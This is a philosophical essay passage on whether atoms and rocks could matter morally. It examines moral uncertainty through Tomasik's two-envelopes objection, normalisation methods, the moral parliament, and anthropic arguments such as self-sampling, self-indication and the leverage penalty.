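A realist about consciousness thinks there is a further fact about whether the rock is in pain, which she might not learn even if she knew where every particle was. A doctor likewise assumes there is an answer when she wonders whether an unresponsive patient is in pain. Ruth, who gave a probability of 10⁻⁷⁰ to each atom feeling as much as a person, is a realist. Her *p* is an ordinary probability, and she can measure the welfare of atoms and people in the same unit, so expected value theory applies to her as it does to the insurer.

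Some views about computation turn the factual question into one about values. *Objective Computation Versus Subjective Computation* uses the name "bold anti-realist pancomputationalism" for a version of the unlimited view on which the observer's choice determines what an object computes. Someone who believes this has nothing to discover about which programs a rock runs. She can only ask which descriptions of the rock she should care about, so for her *w* is a value judgement.

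Realists can be unsure about values too. In *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, Fischer and Sebo (2023) discuss how to compare the welfare of beings made of different materials, such as animals and AI systems. They point out that people disagree about whether welfare consists of pleasure and pain, satisfied desires, flourishing as a living thing or something else. So a realist who was certain that electrons have experiences could still be unsure whether they have welfare. Fischer and Sebo suggest that researchers might estimate how likely each theory of welfare is and how much welfare a being has according to each, then combine the results, though Tomasik objects to this last step.

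### Two elephants and a human

His objection comes from an old puzzle. You choose one of two sealed envelopes, knowing that one holds twice as much money as the other. If yours holds *M*, the other seems equally likely to hold ½*M* or 2*M*, which averages 1.25*M*, so you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The mistake is to treat *M* as one fixed amount. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, you gain $10 by swapping when *M* is $10 and lose $10 when *M* is $20, so on average you gain nothing.

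In an essay on how this puzzle affects the comparison of large and small brains, also on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines that two elephants and one human are about to feel a temporary pain. You can press a button to spare the human or a button to spare the elephants, but not both. You think there is a 50 per cent chance that every animal counts equally and a 50 per cent chance that animals count in proportion to their neurons. Tomasik supposes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. (He took this from an outdated figure, and kept it to preserve the example.)

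| | Animals count equally | Neurons count | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit: sparing the human | | | |
| Sparing the human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparing two elephants | 2 | ½ | 1.25 |
| Unit: sparing two elephants | | | |
| Sparing the human | ½ | 2 | 1.25 |
| Sparing two elephants | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In human units you should spare the elephants, and in elephant units you should spare the human.

If your uncertainty is factual, only one of these sums is right. Suppose you have decided that pleasure is a certain kind of neural firing, and you have measured it in humans but not yet in elephants. The human value is fixed at 1, the elephant value is either ½ or 2, and the average of 1.25 is correct. The sum in elephant units is wrong for the same reason as the argument for swapping envelopes.

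If your uncertainty is moral, you have two scales of value and no measurement that connects them. Multiplying every number on one scale by 1,000 doesn't change which choice is best on that view, but it does change the average. If both views start with the human at 1 and you multiply the neuron-counting view's numbers by 1,000, the human's average becomes 500.5 and the elephants' 251. Tomasik thinks this problem has no solution, whether you are unsure which view is objectively correct or which one you would hold after more thought. He therefore advises against averaging moral weights at all. On his advice, someone torn between valuing a chicken at 2/3 of a human and at 1/10 should not conclude that it is worth 0.38.

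The same difficulty arises in weighing suffering against happiness, which we must do to decide whether livelier matter would be good. Tomasik describes Jim, who has a happy childhood and dies of cancer at 23. On one view, his life gets +10 for happiness and −1 for suffering. On another, his suffering was ten times greater than his happiness, which could be written as +10 and −100 or as +0.1 and −1. If we give each view a probability of one half, Jim's life is bad on average if we use +10 and −100 for the second view, but good if we use +0.1 and −1.

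### Atoms and people in each other's units

Suppose someone is unsure which of two views about the moral importance of atoms is right. She gives 1 per cent credence to the generous view, that an atom matters 10⁻⁶⁰ times as much as a person, and 99 per cent to the strict view, that it matters 10⁻⁹⁰ times as much. She compares the 10¹⁰ people on Earth with the 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

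| | Generous view (1%) | Strict view (99%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit: one person | | | |
| All people | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| All atoms | 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10¹⁸ |
| Unit: one atom | | | |
| All people | 10⁷⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 10¹⁰⁰ |
| All atoms | 10⁸⁰ | 10⁸⁰ | 10⁸⁰ |

Atoms matter a hundred million times as much as people if human welfare is the unit, but people matter 10²⁰ times as much as atoms if the unit is atomic welfare.

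The expected weight of 10⁻¹⁵ that a gentler rule gave to a contrived person in a rock has the same weakness, because it was calculated with a working brain as the unit. If the person in the rock is the unit, the exponential penalty makes a working brain about 10^301,000,000 times as important, and this penalty determines the average instead of the gentler rule.

Most people would say that an atom is worth exactly nothing, in which case it cannot serve as a unit, but the problem of scale remains. Suppose that on the strict view atoms have no value and a person is worth *k* times as much as on the generous view. People then have the higher average if *k* is more than about a hundred million. Neither view implies that *k* is 1, though this may seem obvious, because each only ranks options and compares the gaps between them.

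Tomasik notes that his objection doesn't affect someone who has settled on one exchange rate between atoms and people. If she is sure that an atom matters 10⁻⁶⁰ times as much as a person, the atoms outweigh humanity by 10²⁰ to 10¹⁰ in either unit. She can still average over factual uncertainties, such as how many atoms there are or how long they will last. The two-envelopes problem therefore undermines the argument that we should take atoms seriously just in case they matter, but not the argument that combines a small, definite concern for each atom with an enormous number of atoms.

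### Fixing the unit by what we feel

Some researchers who compare the welfare of different species reply that human pain is a fixed unit. We know from experience how a pricked finger feels, and no discovery about neurons would make it hurt more or less. Only the elephants' pain therefore varies between hypotheses, so we should spare the elephants. When people learned that ice was water, they learned that the world contained more water than they had thought, but the amount in the sea stayed the same. Similarly, learning that elephants feel more than we expected would add to the suffering we know about without making ours less important.

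This reply preserves ordinary expected-value reasoning about animals, but it also leads to the half of the table in which atoms dominate the expected value. If a pricked finger matters equally whether or not atoms suffer, then *k* is 1, and a 1 per cent credence in the generous view is enough for atoms to dominate.

The reply is strongest for someone who is already sure that feeling is what matters and who treats neurons and behaviour as evidence of it. Even then, its defenders are wary of applying their methods to non-biological systems, where that evidence means much less. This makes estimates of *w* less reliable, but an expected-value maximiser still has to use some estimate, and even a tiny one in human units is enough. Tomasik thinks there is no hidden amount of feeling for the evidence to reveal, so for him, giving a pricked finger the same value on both views is another value judgement.

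Critics object that the method gives strange results when two species use it on each other. Suppose human and alien astronauts meet after an accident and can rescue only one victim, a human or an alien. The humans think moral worth depends on the number of neurons, and give the alien a 50 per cent chance of having as many as a human, a 25 per cent chance of having ten times as many and a 25 per cent chance of having a tenth as many. On average the alien is worth 3.025 humans. The aliens, reasoning in the same way, find that the human is worth 3.025 aliens, so each side wants to save the other's companion. Defenders answer that the two sides have different evidence, since neither knows what the other's experience is like. But a being that knew only what it was like to be an atom would have equally good grounds for using that experience as its unit of moral worth, and would conclude that people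 matter most.

Human experience also contains more than one possible unit. Someone may think it equally likely that a pain matters twice as much as a frustrated wish or half as much. If she uses the pain as her unit, the wish is worth 1.25 pains on average, but if she uses the wish, the pain is worth 1.25 wishes on average.

Two theories can even agree across a whole class of cases and still lack a common unit. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. In their example, Annie and Betty are the same age, and a drug would give each of them nine more years of life. Both theories imply that saving two such people is twice as good as saving one, but using one rescue as the common unit gives an exchange rate that depends on the women's age. If the prioritarian measures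 the value of a life by the square root of its length, saving a 16-year-old is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. Saving a 64-year-old is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones.

The choice of unit can decide in advance which of two moral views prevails. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, considers making total and average utilitarianism agree about a world with one inhabitant. In a world with *n* inhabitants, giving everyone one more unit of welfare is then *n* times as valuable on the total view as on the average view, so the total view almost always prevails when the two conflict. Some philosophers consider that a good reason not to compare them this way. A similar problem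 arises if we make a view that counts both atoms and people agree with one that counts only people about the value of human welfare. The view that includes atoms then has more at stake in nearly every decision, except where the effects on atoms and people happen to cancel.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

Some philosophers think moral theories can share a scale, so that an agent can maximise expected choiceworthiness. Baker illustrates this with an agent who could tell a lie to avoid a trivial social awkwardness. She gives Kant's ethics a credence of one third and utilitarianism two thirds. Telling the truth scores 10 on Kant's theory and 1 on the utilitarian one, while lying scores −100 and 2. The expected scores are 4 for telling the truth and −32 for lying, so she should tell the truth, even though she thinks she should probably lie.

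To make such sums meaningful, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose a universal scale of choiceworthiness that belongs to no particular theory. If such a scale exists, *k* has a true value and the two-envelopes problem disappears. But the agent still needs credences about *k*, because each possible value corresponds to a different amplified theory. A one-in-a-million chance that *k* is 10¹⁵ raises the average of *k* to about a billion, which is enough for people to outweigh atoms given the 1 per cent credence in the generous view. A similar chance that the generous view is the amplified one would make atoms outweigh people again. Her decision would depend on which of these two extreme possibilities she found slightly less incredible, and nothing she could observe would help her judge that.

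According to Baker, accepting this would make it a top priority to research which high-stakes moral theories are most plausible, and the search for ever larger stakes would lead from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism.

### Giving every theory an equal say

If theories have no common scale, we can still construct one. Ted Lockhart suggested treating the best option in a decision as equally good on every theory, and the worst option as equally bad. Economists who compare the preferences of different people call this the zero-one rule. Applied to Tomasik's elephants, the rule gives each button a score of one half.

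To see how this approach affects atoms, suppose engineers can build a computer for digital minds out of an asteroid, build it by a slower method that disturbs the atoms less, or leave the asteroid alone. The numbers follow the pattern of an example by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, but with much larger stakes for the view that atoms matter morally.

| | Only people count | Atoms count | Atoms count, rescaled |
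|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Build slowly | 9 | 90 million | 9 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 100 million | 10 |

Suppose the engineers give the view that counts atoms a credence of 1 per cent. If they take the numbers at face value, leaving the asteroid alone scores a million, building slowly scores about 900,000 and building scores 9.9. After rescaling, leaving it alone scores 0.1, building slowly scores 9 and building scores 9.9, so they should build. They should switch to the slower method if their credence in the view that counts atoms rises above 10 per cent, and leave the asteroid alone if it rises above 90 per cent. Replacing 100 million with 100 trillion, and changing the other figures in proportion, would not change the rescaled scores.

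*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for equalising the variance of each theory's scores instead of their range. Variance measures how far the scores of all the options are spread around their average, so it also reflects options between the best and the worst. In the asteroid example, both methods give the same result because the two views assign the same three scores in reverse order. The article treats equalising variance as the best interpretation of the principle of "equal say", which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence.

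Baker objects that equal say makes the agent ignore how much is at stake. He imagines someone who divides her credence equally between Peter Singer's demanding view of what we owe to people in need and Dudeism, a religion modelled on the hero of *The Big Lebowski* that tells its followers to take it easy. It seems clear that she should spend much more on helping others than on bowling and cocktails, but after normalisation the two outlooks have equal influence.

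The objection is especially serious for decisions with only two options. Rescaling makes the difference in value between them the same size on every theory, so the agent chooses the option favoured by the theories that together have more of her credence. This rule lets someone with a 1 per cent credence that atoms matter ignore them. It also requires someone who is 51 per cent sure that hens don't matter to make a billion of them suffer for slightly cheaper eggs.

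Normalising across many decisions at once, as the article recommends, restores some sensitivity to stakes. Suppose an agent expects to face 100 decisions, one of which concerns a permanent change to physics. If only people count, all 100 are equally important. If atoms count, the decision about physics is a million times as important as each of the others. We make the average stakes equal by giving each view an average of 1 point per decision. The view that counts only people then gives every decision 1 point, while the view that counts atoms gives almost 100 points to the decision about physics and about a ten-thousandth of a point to each of the others. With a credence of 1 per cent in the view that counts atoms, the agent narrowly follows it on physics, by 1.00 to 0.99, and ignores it in the other 99 decisions. That view no longer dominates everything she does, but it still determines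 whether physics is permanently changed, even though she is almost certain it is false.

Normalisation can also make a choice depend on options nobody wants. Suppose the engineers give each view a credence of one half, so that building slowly is best. Then somebody mentions that they could fire the asteroid into the sun, which scores 0 if only people count and minus 900 million if atoms count. Stretching the scale to include this option leaves the other three nearly equal on the view that counts atoms, with scores of 9, 9.9 and 10. Building now gets 9.5 overall and building slowly 9.45, so the engineers should reject the new option but switch to building at full speed. The blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that every normalisation has this weakness if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let a single theory dictate the outcome.

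### Following the likeliest theory

An agent could avoid all these comparisons by acting on the moral theory she has the most credence in, an approach philosophers call My Favourite Theory. Someone with a credence of 1 per cent that atoms matter could then ignore them, whatever the stakes.

But this approach gives her no reason to help atoms even when people lose nothing by it. Suppose two designs for a computer are equally good for people, but the second is better for atoms if atoms matter. If only people matter on her favourite theory, she has to regard the designs as equally good, though choosing the second couldn't be worse on either view. MacAskill and colleagues make a similar point about uncertainty between decision theories. They add that if people should simply follow the true theory, they would have no reason to pay even $5 for a book that proved which theory was true. By the same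 reasoning, someone on whose favourite theory only people matter should spend nothing on finding out whether atoms matter.

The approach also depends on how she divides the theories. Suppose she gives 40 per cent of her credence to a view that counts atoms and 20 per cent to each of three views that don't. The approach then requires her to devote herself to atoms, although she thinks they probably don't matter. If she described the other three as versions of one theory, she could ignore atoms.

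### A moral parliament

Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament in which delegates for different moral views bargain over what to do. In the version Baker describes, each view has seats in proportion to the agent's credence in it, but Tomasik bases his shares more loosely on how much he cares. In his essay on physics on the website Reducing Suffering, he suggests the following division of his attention, work and donations.

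| Share | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 10% | Clearly important suffering, such as that of higher animals, especially in nature |
| 25% | Insects and other creatures whose sentience is less certain but whose numbers are vast |
| 40% | Digital minds that may exist in the far future |
| 25% | The most speculative possibilities, such as suffering in fundamental physics |

He doesn't want to play with elegant theories while animals are being eaten alive, but he also doesn't want to ignore what may be immense suffering in strange places. The quarter he gives to physics is a large share, and he says it reflects some sympathy as well as argument. He feels a very slight kinship with a water droplet because, like him, it is a collection of molecules that responds to its surroundings.

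The parliament limits how far one concern can dominate the use of money and time. If the number of atoms turned out to be a trillion times larger, physics would still get 25 per cent of Tomasik's resources, and someone with a credence of 1 per cent could give it 1 per cent. Within that share, however, the largest numbers still determine the priorities, so the search for permanent changes to physics could take up all of it.

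Some decisions can't be divided into shares. For example, a civilisation either makes a permanent change to physics or doesn't. Tomasik would settle such conflicts by a compromise in which each side keeps what it values most and gives way on the rest. Suppose 99 delegates give moral weight only to people and one gives it to atoms. The single delegate could vote with the others on everything that affects people, in return for deciding what happens to empty space after the last person has died. This would give her nearly everything she wanted, at almost no loss to the others. Her view, with 1 per cent of the seats, would then control almost all of the future, but only the part that no other delegate cared about.

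The bargain breaks down if helping atoms requires large sacrifices from people, such as leaving whole galaxies unsettled. The 99 could outvote the one, and then the parliament works like My Favourite Theory. If they have to compromise instead, somebody must decide how to compare one side's concessions with the other's. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that two standard solutions to bargaining problems, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, are ways of normalising. A parliament that used either would therefore be choosing a common scale, with the weaknesses that entails.

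A parliament also protects only against uncertainty about values. Suppose all 100 delegates care only about maximising the expected total of pleasure minus pain, and all have a credence of 10⁻⁶⁰ that every atom feels as much as a person. In expectation, the atoms of the observable universe are then worth 10²⁰ people, ten billion times the population of Earth. If the delegates can do anything to help the atoms, they will vote unanimously to put them first.

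## Rejecting the view as absurd, and the evidence of our own existence

Most people, on hearing that a hundred careful delegates had voted unanimously to put atoms before people, would decide that the delegates had made a mistake somewhere. In a *reductio ad absurdum*, one rejects a set of assumptions because they lead to something absurd. The trouble here is that nobody can consistently accept all five of these claims:

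1. Having a mind consists in implementing the right computation (computational functionalism).
2. Ordinary matter implements such computations, at least weakly (liberal implementation).
3. Welfare adds up without limit.
4. We should maximise expected value.
5. Rocks and empty space do not dominate ethics.

With 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, even a small credence in the first two claims brings the third and fourth into conflict with the fifth, unless each atom's weight is almost unimaginably small. But the conflict doesn't show which claim is false, and people draw opposite conclusions from it. In *Is there suffering in fundamental physics*, Tomasik quotes the philosopher Keith Ward, who said that if people were only very complicated physical mechanisms, he would respect them no more than atoms. Ward thinks people are something more. Tomasik instead argues that because people are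 physical mechanisms and deserve respect, atoms deserve a tiny amount too.

### Who gives up which claim

Mark Bishop gives up functionalism, as Putnam did. He calls his version of Putnam's argument "Dancing with Pixies", and Bishop and Nasuto (2026) restate it in *From Maps to Metabolism*. According to the argument, if functionalism were true, rocks, clouds, rivers and the economy would all be conscious. Bishop and Nasuto consider this worse than embarrassing, because a theory that doesn't distinguish conscious systems from rocks has failed to explain consciousness.

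They illustrate the role of mappings with an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts only when both its inputs are at 5 volts. The gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true", but OR if 0 volts does. They conclude that a computation is somebody's description of a physical process, much as a map describes a landscape, and that a description can't make anything conscious.

The gate doesn't establish that much, because swapping the labels produces only two readings, far fewer than every possible reading. Bishop and Nasuto acknowledge that the choice of readings narrows as circuits become more complex. A functionalist can also say that both readings describe the same pattern of causes and effects, and that this pattern is what matters.

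Bishop and Nasuto base consciousness on metabolism instead of computation. A living organism constantly produces and repairs its own parts, so it has something at stake in what happens to it. Nasuto and colleagues used living rat neurons to control a robot, which showed no sign of agency. Bishop and Nasuto take this as evidence that live tissue isn't enough without a whole self-maintaining body. Their theory excludes rocks, which have no metabolism. But if consciousness is intrinsic to living organisation, as they hold, bacteria seem to have it, and Earth has 10²⁰ bacteria for every person. Someone who abandons functionalism for this theory may have to worry about bacteria instead of rocks.

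Other critics object specifically to functionalism about suffering. If you shake a bag of popcorn, they say, the kernels simulate somebody being tortured under some interpretations but not others. If no fact settles which interpretation is right, people who disagree about what suffers can't resolve their dispute, and functionalists already disagree about animals. These critics want a theory on which every experience corresponds to one precise mathematical object. Such a theory would settle these disputes, but it might still attribute experience to atoms. Tomasik points out that integrated information theory, a leading attempt to measure consciousness, assigns a nonzero amount of it even to hydrogen ions.

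One can also keep functionalism but reject liberal implementation, as Chalmers does by setting stricter conditions. Fitz is a functionalist who goes further than most in treating nature as computation. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025) models the most basic level of reality as a cellular automaton. But Fitz thinks consciousness requires second-order perception, so on this view an atom can compute without feeling anything. Fitz suggests that consciousness arises when many predictive models communicate and form a shared model of themselves.

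Setting limits on value means giving up the third claim, and setting probability thresholds means giving up the fourth. Tomasik keeps the first two claims and gives up part of the fifth.

### When absurdity counts as evidence

People who call the conclusion absurd may mean that a rock couldn't be in pain, or that rocks couldn't matter more than we do. Bishop relies on the first judgement. If we know that rocks feel nothing, that is evidence against any theory of mind that implies they do. But not everyone shares this judgement. *Panpsychism and Ensemble Explanations* quotes Chalmers's remark that intuitions about panpsychism vary heavily with culture and historical period, and Tomasik cites a scholar who regards most traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean philosophy as panpsychist.

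We learn very little about minds from the second judgement. A doctor who discovers that treating an illness would bankrupt her hospital hasn't learned that her patients are healthy. Similarly, whether matter suffers doesn't depend on how badly its suffering would fit with our plans.

The second judgement is better evidence about ethics. We test moral principles partly by asking whether we can accept what they imply in particular cases, so the conviction that people matter more than rocks counts against unlimited addition and expected value theory, but barely against functionalism.

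Tomasik's position is an exception. He thinks no further fact settles whether a rock is conscious, so he could decline to call it conscious because he dislikes the consequences, without this being wishful thinking. He still partly accepts the conclusion.

He does reject Bishop's inference from contrived mappings, and he made his comparison with carving tables out of marble in reply to arguments of that kind. One description is better than another partly because we can do more with it. If we know that a dog's brain is producing thirst signals, we can predict that the dog will look for its water bowl. We could find the same signals in a wall by choosing the right molecules, but that wouldn't let us predict where any molecule will go next.

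This is a good reason not to treat the wall as a dog, but it doesn't rule out simple computations, because describing two protons as repelling each other predicts their behaviour well.

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority*, discusses people who reject arguments with enormous stakes as "too weird" without saying where the reasoning goes wrong. One of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, said that if a philosopher proved that his principles required him to let seagulls peck out his eyes, he wouldn't do it. That seems sensible as a policy for action, but someone who dismisses as "too weird" the idea that atoms suffer still doesn't know whether they do. Carlsmith observes that someone trying to do good can discover things that are strange and true, and that refusing to consider them could make her efforts useless or harmful.

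### Evidence that electrons don't suffer

Vinding offers factual evidence against the view. Some people have genetic conditions that seem to leave them unable to feel pain or to suffer. Their brains are full of subatomic particles, electrical signals and living cells, so none of these can be enough to produce suffering. One might reply that parts of their brains suffer without their knowing it. Vinding answers that the processes these people are aware of also involve countless particles, and those processes don't hurt. Anyone who is currently comfortable provides similar evidence.

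The argument works well against the idea that each particle suffers noticeably, but the sum over all particles depends on much smaller amounts. A human brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms. If each had 10⁻⁶⁰ of a person's capacity for suffering, together they would have 10⁻³⁴ of it, too little for anyone to notice in their own experience. Yet at the same weight, the atoms of the observable universe would matter as much as 10²⁰ people. Vinding presents the absence of pain as evidence against widespread *significant* suffering, and it doesn't support the stronger claim that particles don't suffer at all.

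Vinding's other main reason is that suffering in animals depends on specific genes and intricate neural structures. If any simple process could produce suffering, we would expect to find it associated with a much wider range of structures. He compares suffering with wanting to attend a Taylor Swift concert to share it with one's Instagram followers. Nobody thinks we should be agnostic about whether electrons have this desire, because we understand how much machinery it requires. He grants that suffering is a much less specific kind of experience, but thinks that what we know about its machinery should also lower our credence that electrons suffer.

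Whether the comparison succeeds depends on how closely something must resemble suffering to count at all. Tomasik thinks "suffering" and "happiness" apply in degrees, like "consciousness", a view the researcher Luke Muehlhauser has described as "pan-everythingism about everything". By that standard, an electron presumably also has an extremely faint desire to go to the concert. Many people will find this a good reason to reject the standard, but those who accept it will learn nothing new from the concert example.

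### What a lower credence achieves

Suppose these arguments persuade someone to lower her credence that atoms matter from 1 per cent to one in a million. At 1 per cent, the atoms of the observable universe outweigh the people on Earth in expectation if each atom has more than 10⁻⁶⁸ of a person's moral weight. At one in a million, the threshold is 10⁻⁶⁴, which is ten thousand times higher but still tiny. To raise the threshold to one in a trillion, she would need to lower her credence to 10⁻⁵⁸.

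Credences that small can be reasonable. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a 2013 sequel to the post that introduced Pascal's mugging, Yudkowsky points out that we have to give tiny probabilities to most hypotheses in a very large set of rivals, since their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Someone who shuffles a pack of cards should give each possible order a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸. But the claim that atoms matter slightly isn't one of 10⁵⁸ equally good alternatives, so an argument against it would have to be almost inconceivably reliable to justify such a low credence, far more reliable than the usual arguments in philosophy.

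The fact that she is human may provide a far more effective argument, one that would lower her credence in proportion to the number of hidden minds.

### Being human instead of an atom

A suburban garden can contain as many ants as a city has people. *Ants are not Conscious* (2008) describes a simple argument from such numbers. If ants were conscious, nearly all conscious beings would be creatures like ants, and you would expect to be one of them. You are human, so ants are probably not conscious. The paper treats this version as naive because the result depends on how we group species, and recommends reformulating it.

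The argument relies on the *self-sampling assumption*, a principle that Bostrom made prominent. It tells you to reason as if you were a random member of some *reference class* of observers, such as all conscious beings. Suppose you initially have a credence of 1 per cent that matter contains weak minds, and that if it does, there are 10¹⁰ of them for every human being. A randomly chosen observer then has about one chance in 10¹⁰ of being human. If there are no weak minds, and we ignore other animals, every observer is human. By Bayes' theorem, your credence in weak minds after taking into account that you are human should be

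(0.01 × 10⁻¹⁰) ÷ (0.01 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 10⁻¹²

Larger numbers of weak minds lower the credence further:

| Weak minds per human, if they exist | Credence after learning you are human | Expected number per human |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | about 10⁻¹² | about 0.01 |
| 10²⁰ | about 10⁻²² | about 0.01 |
| 10⁷⁰ | about 10⁻⁷² | about 0.01 |

The expected importance of hidden minds no longer grows with their number. Pascal had the same defence against the mugger's larger promises, but it had seemed unavailable for hidden minds. Even if each weak mind mattered as much as a person, all of them together would have only about 1 per cent of humanity's expected importance.

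*Panpsychism and Ensemble Explanations* raises a related problem that doesn't depend on this calculation. Few planets can support life, so it may seem remarkable that we are on one that does. The usual explanation is that there are so many planets that some were bound to be suitable, and observers could only find themselves on those. But if rocks and gases are observers too, then almost all observers are in places without life, and the explanation no longer accounts for why we are not. Our situation is like meeting a stranger just as she learns that she has won the lottery. The large number of tickets explains why somebody won, but not why the stranger we happened to meet was a winner.

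That problem arises for any theory on which most observers are inanimate, including a functionalist one. According to the paper, a panpsychist could deny that our location needs explaining, and the failure to explain it is a disadvantage to be weighed against panpsychism's advantages. That failure alone therefore doesn't justify a credence of 10⁻⁷².

### The self-indication assumption

The *self-indication assumption*, an alternative to self-sampling, removes the whole effect. Under this assumption, your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. In the example with 10¹⁰ weak minds per human, existing at all multiplies the odds in favour of weak minds by about 10¹⁰. Learning that you are human divides the odds by the same factor, so your credence returns to 1 per cent.

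Carlsmith argues that self-indication is the better rule. The best-known objection to it is Bostrom's case of the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have two equally well-supported theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Before they run an experiment to decide between the theories, a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Carlsmith thinks we should consider accepting that the philosopher is right.

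If you aren't sure which rule to use, you lose most of the protection. Suppose you are 99 per cent confident in self-sampling and 1 per cent confident in self-indication, and you average the credences they recommend. With 10⁷⁰ atoms per human, self-sampling recommends a credence of almost zero that atoms matter, and self-indication recommends 1 per cent. The average is about one in 10,000. The break-even weight is then 10⁻⁶⁶, only 100 times higher than before you considered your own existence.

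There are good reasons not to be certain of self-sampling. A randomly chosen conscious being would have to be you if you were the only one, but the chance is about one in eight billion if eight billion other people are conscious. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) concludes that unrestricted self-sampling therefore pushes us towards believing that nobody else is conscious. If we sample moments of experience instead of whole lives, it also pushes us towards denying that our past and future selves are conscious. A milder conclusion is that other people exist and behave normally but feel nothing, which the paper finds almost as bizarre.

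A defender can reply that we have strong evidence for other people's minds, since their brains and behaviour are like ours, and no comparable evidence for the minds of atoms. But that evidence would have to favour other people's minds by more than eight billion to one just to cancel the effect of sampling. I would hesitate to rest a credence of 10⁻⁷² on a rule that so strongly favours the view that mine is the only mind.

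### Whether weak minds are observers

The calculation also assumes that you could have been an atom. Pruss (2017) discussed the version about insects on his blog, where readers objected that the conclusion depends entirely on the choice of reference class. One pointed out that if you knew only that you were alive, it would also be surprising that you weren't an insect, although everybody knows that insects are alive. Another said that, given everything else he knew, it wasn't very surprising that he wasn't an insect.

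The obvious reason to sample from conscious beings rather than living ones is that only a conscious being can wonder what it is. An ant probably can't do that, and an atom certainly can't, even if it has feelings. If the reference class includes only beings that can, a randomly chosen member is human whether or not atoms matter, so your credence that atoms matter stays at 1 per cent. Their welfare may still count, because a being can suffer without reflecting on its situation. So the less mental life people attribute to atoms, the less being human can reassure them that atoms don't matter.

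If atoms are in the reference class, it seems wrong to count each one as a full member. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) points out that under ordinary self-sampling, a being jumps from no weight to full weight as soon as it has any consciousness. The paper proposes sampling in proportion to the amount of consciousness instead, which would make human experience more typical than a simple count of minds suggests. *Mindless Sensationalism* takes a similar approach and suggests that we may find ourselves human because human experiences make up most of the total, even if other intelligent beings outnumber us.

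This change reduces the surprise of being human, but it also reduces what the weak minds are worth. Let *W* be their combined weight for each human being, if they exist. The chance of being human is then 1 ÷ (1 + *W*), and after taking this into account, their expected weight per human is

*pW* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 + *W*))

which is always less than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). For a prior credence *p* of 1 per cent, it can't exceed about 0.0101, however many atoms there are and whatever each one weighs.

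Unlike a threshold or a limit on value, this also affects Omar, who gave a probability of one half to the view that atoms together have the weight of twenty billion people. In a world of ten billion people, his *W* is 2. Taking into account that he is human lowers his credence from one half to one quarter, and the atoms' expected weight from ten billion people to five billion. For Ruth, the atoms' expected weight becomes negligible. However, someone with a prior credence of 90 per cent could still give atoms up to nine times the expected weight of people.

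Omar can use this formula only if his weights measure how much experience there is, because how much he has decided to care has no bearing on which being he was likely to be. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, adds that reference classes are arbitrary and correspond to nothing physically real. He considers starting from physics instead of observers. In one natural version, you begin as a random lump of matter, and the chance that such a lump is a human brain is the same whether or not other lumps feel anything. Being human would then leave your credence unchanged.

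*Antropocentric Bias* gives some support to starting from physical things, with an example in which the same kind of inference works without observers. If you have a green ball and don't know which of two groups it came from, you should bet on the larger group. But Tomasik found problems with physics-based sampling too, including a risk of solipsism in one version. In a 2015 update to *Anthropics without reference classes*, he concluded that much of his earlier reasoning was confused and that you should think of yourself as all your copies at once, which removes most such puzzles.

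### Copies of you in the rocks

Atoms performing simple computations would have minds very unlike ours. But under contrived mappings, rocks would also contain people, some of whom would have exactly your present thoughts. If these people counted as much as you do, almost every instance of you would be in a rock.

Mallah hopes to work out what observers should expect to see by counting independent implementations of the relevant computations, and notes that without some theory of consciousness we have no grounds for calling a brain more conscious than a rock. If we counted contrived implementations in full, rocks would implement your present state followed by every possible next state. Most of those next states are chaotic, so you should expect the world to turn into noise within a second. The world stays orderly, and on the self-sampling assumption this is strong evidence against counting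 contrived implementations in full.

The same reasoning applies to the late universe. Tomasik asks why we aren't fluctuations ourselves if empty space keeps fluctuating almost forever. Our orderly experience gives us some reason to doubt either that the fluctuations continue or that they have minds like ours.

Self-indication gives the opposite result for copies. Its usual form favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers who have exactly your evidence. If you began with a one-in-a-billion credence that 10³⁰ rocks each contain a copy of you, you would become almost certain that they do. You would then expect chaos at every moment and be wrong every time, but the order you saw wouldn't change your mind, since rocks would also implement every orderly history. This seems harder to accept than the Presumptuous Philosopher. The difficulty disappears if each contrived copy counts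 only in proportion to a tiny implementation weight.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar correction for Pascal's mugging. If a universe contains *X* people, only a few, say 100, can be in a position to decide what happens to all of them. Before looking at any evidence, you should therefore give yourself a chance of at most about 100/*X* of being one of them. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky calls this a *leverage penalty*. When the mugger increases the number of lives he promises to save, your credence falls in proportion, so the expected number of lives saved stays the same. Yudkowsky thinks we also need the ordinary penalty for complicated hypotheses, because otherwise the expected values of ever larger promises could still add up to infinity.

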